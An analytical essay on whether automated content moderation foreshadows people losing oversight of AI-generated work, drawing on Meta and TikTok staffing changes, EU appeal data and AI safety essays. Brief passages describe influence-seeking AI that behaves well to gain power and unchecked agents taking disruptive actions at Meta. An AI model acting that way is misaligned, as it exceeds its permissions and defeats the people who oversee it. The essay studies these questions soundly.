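# Is the automation of content moderation a good guide to losing oversight of AI work?

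## How posts and AI work are checked, and what the comparison claims

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, accounts or adverts break a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. Large social media platforms once relied on people to judge the posts that users reported, but software now makes most of the decisions. In the first half of 2025, software made about four in five removals of ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

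Some people see the automation of content moderation as a preview of what will happen to AI work, meaning the code, research, analysis and other substantial output that AI systems make for people to use. They argue that if machines took over judging posts, machines will take over judging code and research too, and people will lose oversight, which is the ability to find out whether a system is doing what they want and to correct it when it is not. Others reply that people still write the moderation rules, check samples and decide appeals. A third group thinks short posts are too unlike complex work for the comparison to be very informative.

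Few writers have argued the comparison at length, so anyone assessing it has to reconstruct much of the argument from writing about either content moderation or the oversight of AI work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) is a rare paper that makes the comparison explicitly. It warns that red teamers, who attack AI systems on purpose to find their faults, could lose their ability to oversee that work if it is automated, and it cites moderation as a precedent. However, its example is only that moderation software can give human moderators more to read by wrongly flagging harmless posts.

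In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, without preventing any crime. For a while, people would notice such gaps and fix the measures. Christiano expects this work eventually to become too hard for human reasoning, at which point machines will take it over too, again pursuing something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The essay's second half adds systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. If such systems can outthink people, catching them will also require machines.

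In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar outcome that doesn't require AI to scheme. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Once AI removes that dependence, votes and purchases lose much of their influence. They expect firms that insist on strict human checking to fall behind rivals that do not, and they think AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to follow anyway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Neither Christiano nor Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on content moderation, but the comparison would give them a documented case of people stepping back from judging things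 one by one.

### A reported post

Suppose a user posts a captioned image on Facebook and another user reports it as hateful. Software has normally checked the post before the report arrives. One check, called matching, turns an image or video into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of material already found to break the rules. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, gives the example of PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse material. Facebook typically removes exact and near-exact copies at once, but a near-exact copy can have a different meaning from the original. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading health headline, an equally misleading screenshot of it, and a third version in which two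 changed words make the headline true. Software struggles to detect this difference, which people see easily.

If nothing matches, classifiers check the post. A classifier is a program that assigns content to a category, such as "breaks the rule" or "does not", usually with a score. At Meta, a separate system uses the classifier's prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The action depends on thresholds. Kayyali writes that platforms have run hate speech classifiers so that a middling score sends a post to a person and only a very high score removes it automatically. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before taking content down.

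Changing the threshold for removing posts reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rule. The prevalence, the share of everything posted or viewed that breaks the rule, is then 1%. With a strict threshold, the software removes 50 posts, 48 of them rightly. Its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rule, is 96%, but its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it removed, is only 48%. With a looser threshold, it removes 140 posts, 84 of them rightly. Recall rises to 84%, but precision falls to 60% and it wrongly removes 56 posts. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that removed nothing would score 99%. Kayyali warns that a platform can advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures.

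When a user reports a post for breaking Facebook's own rules, software may decide the matter without human review, as Meta explained in November 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain moderation decisions, report on automation and offer appeals. Meta manually handles all reports that a post is illegal under the DSA, applying the original decision to duplicates. Tumblr's *Digital Services Act* page goes further and promises that a human will review any report.

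Posts that need human review join a queue, which software orders by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A user's report does not guarantee a place near the front. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, but Meta changed this because too many of those reports concerned trivial or plainly harmless posts. Meta's *How review teams work* adds that posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard cases to specialists. The reviewer decides and records which policy the post broke, and that record helps train the classifiers.

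Under the DSA, the platform must then give the affected user a statement of reasons, which records the decision. The statement sets out what the platform did, the facts and the rule or law it relied on, whether it used automation to find the post or decide on it, and how the user can seek redress. A copy goes into a public database run by the European Commission. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) uses these statements as its data.

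The person who posted can then appeal a removal, and the person who reported the post can appeal a decision to leave it up. If Meta stands by its decision, the user may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed cases. EU users can also turn to outside bodies certified under the DSA. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about removed content, content left up and suspended accounts on six platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

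The last stage checks the system as a whole. Before Meta fully launches a new tool, it runs the tool without letting it act, logs what it would have done, and has reviewers assess the results. After launch, Meta tracks how many users appeal and how often they win, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look unusual. It also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. An audit sample is a set of decisions, ideally drawn at random, that people check to estimate the error rate of the whole. Unlike appeals, it can reveal mistakes that nobody complained about. Meta treats the rate at which it reverses automated decisions as only a rough sign of accuracy, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error.

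Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer AI systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. Under the plan, people will still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions, including the final ruling when a user appeals against a disabled account.

### An AI-written code change

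Suppose a developer asks an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, to make an online shop accept discount codes. The agent searches the project's files, drafts a plan, edits the code and runs it. At some steps it stops to ask the developer to approve an action. These requests can come in quick succession, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

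Next, unit tests each run one small piece of the program on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a 10% discount code on a $50 order should give $45. The agent may have written some of these tests. A change can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody thought to test, such as a customer entering two codes at once. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers overseeing coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, and to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

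How the change is reviewed depends on the team. A colleague may read it line by line, or glance at a summary and click "approve". A second AI system may examine it and list possible faults, which a person or the first agent then fixes. Or the project's settings may let the change through without review as soon as the tests pass. The team then merges the change into the main body of code and releases it, sometimes to a small group of customers first. If orders start to fail, the team can usually restore the old version. A subtler fault, such as a discount that is slightly too large, may go unnoticed for months.

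Little has been documented about how developers do this checking in practice. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what a system does, and they stress that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

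For both posts and AI work, we can measure the human share, which is the fraction of decisions or outputs that a person examines before or soon after they take effect. Measuring it for code already means deciding whether glancing at a change and clicking "approve" counts as examining it.

### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy uses a source, here content moderation, to draw a conclusion about a target, here the checking of AI work. In its simplest form, according to Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too.

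An argument from analogy can cite many resemblances and still be weak. Bartha borrows an example in which "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect this of congruent line segments. Posts and code also share many features that don't support the comparison, such as being stored on servers.

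The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. Her causal condition requires the known similarities to be causally related, in the source, to the feature one wants to infer in the target. She also ruled out analogies whose target is known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. Once they found that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

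Bartha thinks both conditions are broadly right but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, yet his argument was reasonable. Bartha therefore requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the conclusion. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. In his entry, Bartha also distinguishes between analogies that give an idea a degree of probability and those that give it just enough support to be worth investigating.

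### Four claims

People could use the moderation comparison to support at least four different conclusions.

1. A forecast: the human share of review will fall for AI work, as it fell for posts.
2. A causal claim: volume, cost and speed push people out of review.
3. A warning: people will lose the power to notice and correct errors.
4. A proposal for measurement: the human share is a good gauge of how much oversight people have.

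The forecast requires AI work to share the conditions that accompanied the fall in human moderation. It doesn't require a full explanation of that fall, much as Franklin didn't need a theory of lightning. The conditions presumably include more items than people can read, automatic checkers that organisations consider good enough, and freedom to use them. A law requiring human sign-off on certain kinds of code would be a critical difference, as would customers refusing to buy unreviewed work.

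Claim 2 has to meet something close to Hesse's causal condition. Volume, cost and speed must have driven the change in moderation, and must affect AI work in the same way. Neither is obvious. Tarleton Gillespie observes in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that people often cite the size of platforms to justify automation as desirable or even inevitable. A reason given to justify automation may not be what caused it. Kayyali notes another cause, EU legislation that has pushed platforms towards more automation. For AI work, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be a cause of the right kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) offers a more specific mechanism, in which anyone can easily submit AI output, review capacity grows slowly, and review becomes nominal once volume stays above capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar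 condition "oversight saturation". In both accounts, people may still be reviewing the work but approving things they have barely read. Volume could therefore make review nominal while the human share stayed high, which would make claim 2 partly right and the forecast wrong.

The comparison supports the warning only if people became worse at finding and fixing moderation mistakes as they stepped back from individual decisions, and if the reason for that decline also applies to code and research. A fall in the human share of the work in both fields is not enough. One possible reason is loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operators are when they have to step in. Another is the drift that Christiano describes, in which the measures people rely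 on gradually stop reflecting what they care about. If audits and appeals have kept moderation errors visible and correctable, the comparison would count against the warning.

Claim 4 holds only if the human share and the ability to catch and correct errors have moved together in moderation, and also do so for AI work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a related measure for the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. The human share would understate oversight at an organisation that examines few items but samples them well, and overstate it at one whose reviewers approve everything.

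## The view that moderation shows human evaluation giving way to automation

Reconstructed in its strongest form, the argument for treating moderation as a preview of AI work runs as follows:

1. People post far more on social media than reviewers can read.
2. Platforms first brought in software to help reviewers, mostly by finding posts for them to judge.
3. The software became cheaper than reviewers and, on the companies' own tests, more accurate.
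4. The companies then cut human review.
5. They did not reverse the cuts.
6. The same pressures act on organisations that use AI work.

The conclusion is that people will stop examining most AI work too. Premises 1 to 5 are about history, and dated events support most of them fairly well, but premise 6 is weaker.

### From finding posts to deciding on them

Premise 1 hardly needs arguing. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the US think tank AEI, cites 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video a day. Watching that video once would take 90,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. Even if only a small fraction of posts are antisocial, there are too few moderators to keep up, according to several studies cited in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022). In an essay for the magazine Logic, Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech,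 described one consequence: even child sexual abuse material, which is illegal and almost universally abhorred, can be found on popular platforms, if only briefly.

For years, platforms made fairly limited use of automation, such as spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching. EFF, a US digital rights group, dates the change to about 2017, when Facebook described its "fairly recent" use of AI to identify and remove violent extremist material. Facebook also warned that there was no easy technical fix. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% "before any human sees it". He also said the company was developing tools to flag other kinds of bad activity for its staff.

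According to AEI, Zuckerberg said in March 2021 that AI, rather than a person, handled more than 95% of the hate speech that Facebook took down. Over three years, he had gone from describing software that flags posts to describing software that deals with them. This suggests that people were making fewer decisions, but it doesn't prove it, since a reviewer may still decide what to do with a post that software has found.

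It is also unclear how much the early software helped moderators. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that automation may have made their work harsher, because employers expected them to work faster without giving them more support. Many moderators left, and some sued.

The pandemic sped up automation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In early 2020, platforms suddenly had far fewer reviewers at work while people were using social media much more. EFF asked companies to make their new automated processes temporary, and warned that emergency measures often outlast the emergency. In 2026 it concluded that automation had become a permanent part of moderation.

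EFF seems right that moderation has moved toward automation, but at least one platform partly reversed this. In September 2020, YouTube said it was returning more of the work to human reviewers because its software had removed too many videos that broke no rule. Premise 5 is therefore false if it means that no company ever gave work back to people. The evidence better fits a weaker version, that such reversals were partial and automation continued to grow afterwards.

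### TikTok's job cuts

In October 2024, TikTok told at least 125 of the about 500 people in its UK moderation and safety division that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). It also told about 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, that it was making them redundant. The company told UK staff by email that the changes would let it make more use of "advanced technology", and it told the Bureau that automated systems were already removing 80% of the content that broke its rules.

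TikTok cut trust and safety staff, who keep harmful content off the platform, in February 2025 and again in July 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported that the 2026 round affected Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian newsletter on misinformation, reported that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, and that the company cited "the latest technological innovations".

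By August, TikTok was planning 320 new posts in Dublin to offset some of the job losses, but about 300 workers would still lose their jobs overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Weeks later it announced another round of layoffs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026). Its Irish staff costs had already fallen by 10% in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600* (2026), although that figure covers all staff, not only moderators.

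TikTok was also moving work to other people, which weakens these cuts as evidence for premise 4. The 2024 email promised closer collaboration with outside contractors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that one of TikTok's contractors paid some moderators in Colombia as little as £235 a month in 2022, when UK moderators earned about £2,000. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes both TikTok and Meta as betting on AI while moving some of the work elsewhere.

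If a contractor abroad takes over a Dublin moderator's work, TikTok's headcount falls but the human share of moderation does not. According to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring*, TikTok confirmed in 2026 that it was concentrating trust and safety staff in regional hubs but did not disclose how many employees this affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the work went to software.

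### Meta's change in 2026

Meta offers better evidence because the reports about it cover human review itself as well as jobs. On 19 March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, and that the new systems use large language models. Older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang, which language models are supposed to handle better.

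Meta published some early test results with the announcement:

- The new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.
- They stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer.

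If these results hold up, the software is appealing both because it is cheap and because it catches things that people miss. Meta said that people would still review some content, and that software would take on work better suited to it, such as repetitive reviews of graphic material.

In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. Some of those who left had worked on its integrity teams, which deal with disinformation, hate speech and harassment, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

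The *Financial Times* reported in June that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. The company planned further reductions by the end of December, possibly of more than 90% for some types of content. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the plans, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. These percentages cover only work that would otherwise have gone to people, not all moderation. People still usually handled users' appeals.

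The *Financial Times* also reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that some staff thought it was happening too fast. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), these staff said the models sometimes blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported that Meta also denied that the purpose was to save money and pointed to quality. Meta said that in tests since March, language models had on average made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations.

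These figures are relative, so they don't show how often reviewers or models get a decision wrong. If reviewers made 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the models would make 87, and where reviewers found 100 violations, the models would find 110. The figures also come from Meta, the company making the change, though Meta describes a demanding test in which it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the system.

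On 25 November, the *Guardian* published complaints from several Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described moderation as running on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Staff said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts. They also said users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed.

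Meta replied that its latest tests still showed the same gains over human reviewers and that users could appeal. It said that the same rules applied to everyone on its platforms and that claims of politically biased enforcement were baseless.

Meta and its critics could both be right about accuracy, which can improve on average while getting worse for some users. Suppose reviewers made 800 mistakes in widely used languages and 200 in the others. If the software made 570 and 300 instead, it would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the less common languages. Meta could settle this by publishing its results for each language.

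One outside count suggests a change. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly count rose about sixfold. However, the group may simply be hearing about more cases, and the totals don't show which takedowns were mistakes or whether software made the decisions.

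Meta's case strongly supports premise 4, if the *Financial Times* had its figures right, and supports premise 3 to the extent that one trusts Meta's tests. It is too recent to be much evidence for or against premise 5. Meta was defending the change at the end of November, when it was only eight months old. YouTube partly returned to human review about six months after its own shift, so a reversal at Meta would not be especially late.

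### Whether the same causes act on AI work

Premise 6 depends on what drove automation in moderation. The usual explanations are volume, cost, speed and harm to moderators' health.

The clearest parallel between content moderation and AI work is the growing volume of material to review. At Meta, changes to the code of internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year as AI agents wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. With the same number of reviewers, each would have 3.2 times as many changes to read. Changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%.

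Unlike a platform, which has little control over how much its users post on a given day, a company can decide how much code its agents write. If reviewers fall behind, it can slow the agents down. Much of the extra code at Meta did not become features, so Meta might have lost little by slowing its agents.

Companies have financial reasons both to automate the review of AI work and to keep people doing it. An hour of review by an engineer or scientist costs far more than an hour by a contract moderator, so automating it saves more money. But mistakes in code are also more likely to hurt the company that made them, since its own systems may fail, whereas most of the loss from a wrongly removed post falls on the user.

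Meta's major technical and security incidents rose by 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%, The Next Web reported. Unchecked agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions", according to an internal post from April, though they may not explain the whole increase. Losses like these give a company a reason to keep checking code. It has less reason to check a market analysis or a literature review whose errors may never be noticed. If companies drop human review because of its cost, they will probably drop it for that kind of work first.

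Moderating posts quickly mattered partly because a harmful post can spread while it waits for a reviewer. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that some laws and codes, including Germany's NetzDG, also set deadlines for removing posts. A code change usually does no harm while it waits for review, but a company can still lose its lead over competitors by waiting.

That kind of pressure has already affected the review of complex work at Meta. The company used to have people assess whether a planned feature could threaten privacy or cause other harm. In 2025 it began automating these reviews and giving product teams more say over the risks, and its chief privacy officer for product said this would apply in 90% of cases, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). The US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that one motive was to move faster amid competition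 from TikTok, OpenAI and others.

A new feature is much more like a piece of AI work than a post is, so this case is some of the best support for premise 6. Unlike in moderation, some of the judgement went to the teams whose products were under review, which is worrying because those teams have an interest in launching them.

Moderation harms reviewers in ways that reviewing AI work mostly does not. Moderators have to watch beheadings, child abuse and suicides, often to the end, to decide which rule a video breaks. RMIT reports that doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators from one consultancy with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* quotes Gillespie, who writes that the strongest argument for automating moderation may be that this harm leaves no other ethical way to do it, even if machines do it badly. EFF agrees that sparing moderators is the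 main benefit of automation, but adds that the people who train the AI models see similar material.

Reading code or checking a statistical analysis may be tedious, but it rarely traumatises the people who do it. Companies that want to automate this work therefore lack what may be the best moral argument platforms had for automating moderation, which is that it spares moderators from trauma. This should make it easier to object to automating the work, although it is hard to know how much the argument influenced platforms.

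AI red teaming is an exception, because testers may have to write and read disturbing material for hours. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* finds the same motives for automation there as in moderation: lower costs, greater scale and less harm to workers. It calls the history of moderation "a cautionary parallel". By its account, companies considered the human workforce too expensive even though they often underpaid moderators. Public concern about moderators' suffering then added to the pressure for automation, when it could have led to better conditions and more use of their expertise.

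The paper's example is close to AI work, since red teaming is a way of checking what AI systems do. But the paper presents moderation as a mistake to avoid, and it proposes automation that would make red teamers more skilled. For example, software could produce variations on an attack written by an expert, or introduce new recruits to disturbing material gradually. Its authors evidently believe that companies could still handle red teaming differently.

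### Whether platforms had a choice

In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie questions whether the size of platforms justifies automating moderation. Even if companies could automate it effectively, he argues, it isn't clear that they should. A platform that can't moderate what its users post could hire more reviewers, grow more slowly or limit how far unreviewed posts spread. These options would cost money, and companies mostly preferred not to pay. If so, companies chose to run services too large for people to review and then cited that size as the reason for automating, so volume did not force people out of review.

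Heer makes a similar point about Meta in 2026. He writes that human and AI moderation both have serious problems, but that every decision Meta made to expand its platforms contributed to them. He doubts that Meta could have become a household name while staying at a manageable size.

Someone who expects the same to happen with AI work can accept nearly all of this. The forecast is about what organisations will do, and it can be right even if they have alternatives. If large companies chose automation once it was cheaper and seemed good enough, others may well make the same choice about code and research. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes this more likely, and a firm under that pressure has little real choice.

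This reply preserves the forecast but weakens the claim that volume, cost and speed cause organisations to remove people from review. Those pressures would lead to automation only where the people in charge were willing to accept the results. Moderation would then be a good guide to organisations with incentives like Meta's and TikTok's, where users bear most of the losses from mistakes. It would be a worse guide to an organisation such as a bank that has to compensate its customers when its software fails.

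Meta's plans for its own staff show that companies sometimes hold back from automating work. Early in 2026 it explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents, according to The Next Web. In May, hours before the first round of layoffs, Zuckerberg cancelled planning for a second round. Reuters could not establish why. In July he told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected, but that he still expected benefits within three to six months.

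## The view that people keep control through rules and appeals

A person can control a moderation system without judging individual posts, so the job cuts at TikTok and Meta do not settle whether people have lost control of moderation. A traffic engineer who sets the timing of the lights controls a junction without directing any cars. Perhaps people have likewise moved from judging posts to governing the system that moderates them, and have even gained control by doing so. Few writers have made this argument in full, but it can be reconstructed from Meta's plans, EU law and the account of an experienced policy writer.

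### Rules that software reads

In its March 2026 plan, Meta said that experts would design, train and oversee the AI systems and make the most complex decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It also said that its Community Standards, the public rules for its platforms, would not change as part of the shift. If Meta keeps to this, software will apply rules that people wrote, and people will handle the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. But Meta gave no figure for how many decisions people would still make. It said people would play "a key role" in these decisions, which could mean anything from studying a case to approving a recommendation.

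Writing rules gives people control only if the rules determine what happens to posts. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks they often don't when humans moderate. In a talk published in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), he said that moderators read the rules once, form a rough idea of them and rely on it until they get into trouble. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed specific things to remove, plus anything else sexually explicit. Moderators immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. Even 12 Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material agreed only about 40% of the time on what to report.

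Older classifiers had the same problem because they learned to predict what moderators would decide. They were also slow to catch up when a rule changed, because moderators had to learn the new version and then label thousands of posts before engineers could retrain the software.

Willner proposed giving the written policy to a large language model instead. The method works roughly like this:

1. The model receives the full policy along with each post.
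2. It classifies the post and can point to the clause it relied on.
3. A policy writer compares the model's decisions with their own.
4. Where the two differ, the writer asks the model for an explanation, edits the policy and runs the posts again.

If the model removes a photo of a couple kissing, the policy writer can add a sentence saying that kissing is not sexually explicit, and the model will apply the new text to the next post it receives, wherever it comes from. Writers can also test several drafts of a rule on the same posts before choosing one. Willner compared the older way of drafting policy to astrology, because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their words. He said that he and a couple of engineers got GPT-4 to agree with more than 90% of his decisions within a week or two.

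Willner's method is the best argument that people can gain control while judging fewer posts. One person can change millions of decisions by editing a sentence of the policy, even though people may make almost none of those decisions themselves. On a platform with thousands of moderators who half remember the rules, people make a much larger share of the decisions, but the policy writers may have less influence over what happens to posts.

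The method has limits, and Willner acknowledged several. Models make mistakes and have biases, though he thinks a fixed set of biases is easier to study than those of a constantly changing workforce. At Airbnb, where he also worked, outsourced trust and safety staff stayed about nine months on average. Language is also vague. Someone who calls a friend an elephant might mean that the friend is old, fat, wise or a Republican, and no policy text can settle which. Agreement with Willner is also not quite the same as accuracy, and a 10% disagreement rate would mean 100,000 different decisions per million posts.

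A model that applies a written policy consistently will also apply the policy's bad rules consistently. Human moderators might ignore a rule that produced absurd results, or at least apply it unevenly. Control through rules therefore depends on finding out quickly when a rule produces bad results. People can find out by auditing samples of decisions, which is the third role they keep, or by hearing from the users affected.

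### How an appeal works in the EU

The DSA requires people to be involved when a user complains about a decision on a post, but not in the original decision. Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give its reasons and tell the user about outside bodies that can review the dispute.

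Article 20(6) adds that platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A platform can therefore let software remove a post without human involvement, but it can't let software alone reject the user's complaint.

A user who loses an appeal can go to an outside dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. It doesn't rule on whether content is illegal, but a newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), does. In September it began taking complaints about such content, including deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Its service is free for users, and platforms pay the costs of decisions that go against them.

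Many people use the first stage, which is an appeal through the platform's own system. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions this way in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Judging by these numbers, people could also review every appeal if platforms paid for it. Over two years, 165 million appeals come to about 226,000 a day. At two minutes each, about 940 people working eight hours a day could review them for all the platforms. At ten minutes each, it would take about 4,700 people, which large companies could afford.

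### What the overturn rates mean

Far fewer disputes reach the outside bodies. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, the European Commission reported. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives a fuller breakdown for one of them:

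| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Across all types, the Centre overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193 after seeing the content, an overturn rate of 59%. In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those as overturned would raise the rate to 88%, but nobody had checked whether the platform was right in those cases.

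The missing content matters most for suspended accounts. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms often say they cannot find it, or they send something else, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Disputes about posts left up are easier to review because the Centre can often follow a link to the post.

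The Centre's overturn rate rose to 74% in its next report, which covers October 2025 to September 2026. That rate includes only the nearly 5,000 decisions in which reviewers could see the content, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The Centre received 43,000 disputes over the same period, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It also asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

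None of these percentages is the platforms' overall error rate, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, an error rate of 5%. The owners of 200 wrongly removed posts appeal, and so do the owners of 200 posts that broke the rules. A perfect reviewer would reverse half of these decisions. If the platform had wrongly removed 2,000 posts and the same number of owners from each group had appealed, the reviewer would still reverse half, although the error rate would be 20%.

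For the same reason, the rise from 59% to 74% doesn't show that platforms got worse. The kinds of dispute changed between the two reports, which overlap by six months. By March 2026, the Centre had decided only 45 cases about scams left online. The later report has more than 1,000, and the Centre found a breach of the rules in 86% of them. Without those cases, the later overturn rate would be about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise. Users may also have brought stronger cases, or platforms may have made more mistakes.

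Appeals are still valuable, even though they don't show the error rate or how many mistakes remain. Users got almost 50 million decisions reversed, and each reversal can help a platform find a faulty rule or classifier.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

An appeal can correct a wrongful removal only if the user knows about the removal, understands the reason for it and thinks objecting is worth the effort. According to Ströbele Romero's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026), Meta has suspended the accounts of organisations and individuals without giving them a clear reason. A user who doesn't know which post led to the suspension can hardly argue that it was harmless.

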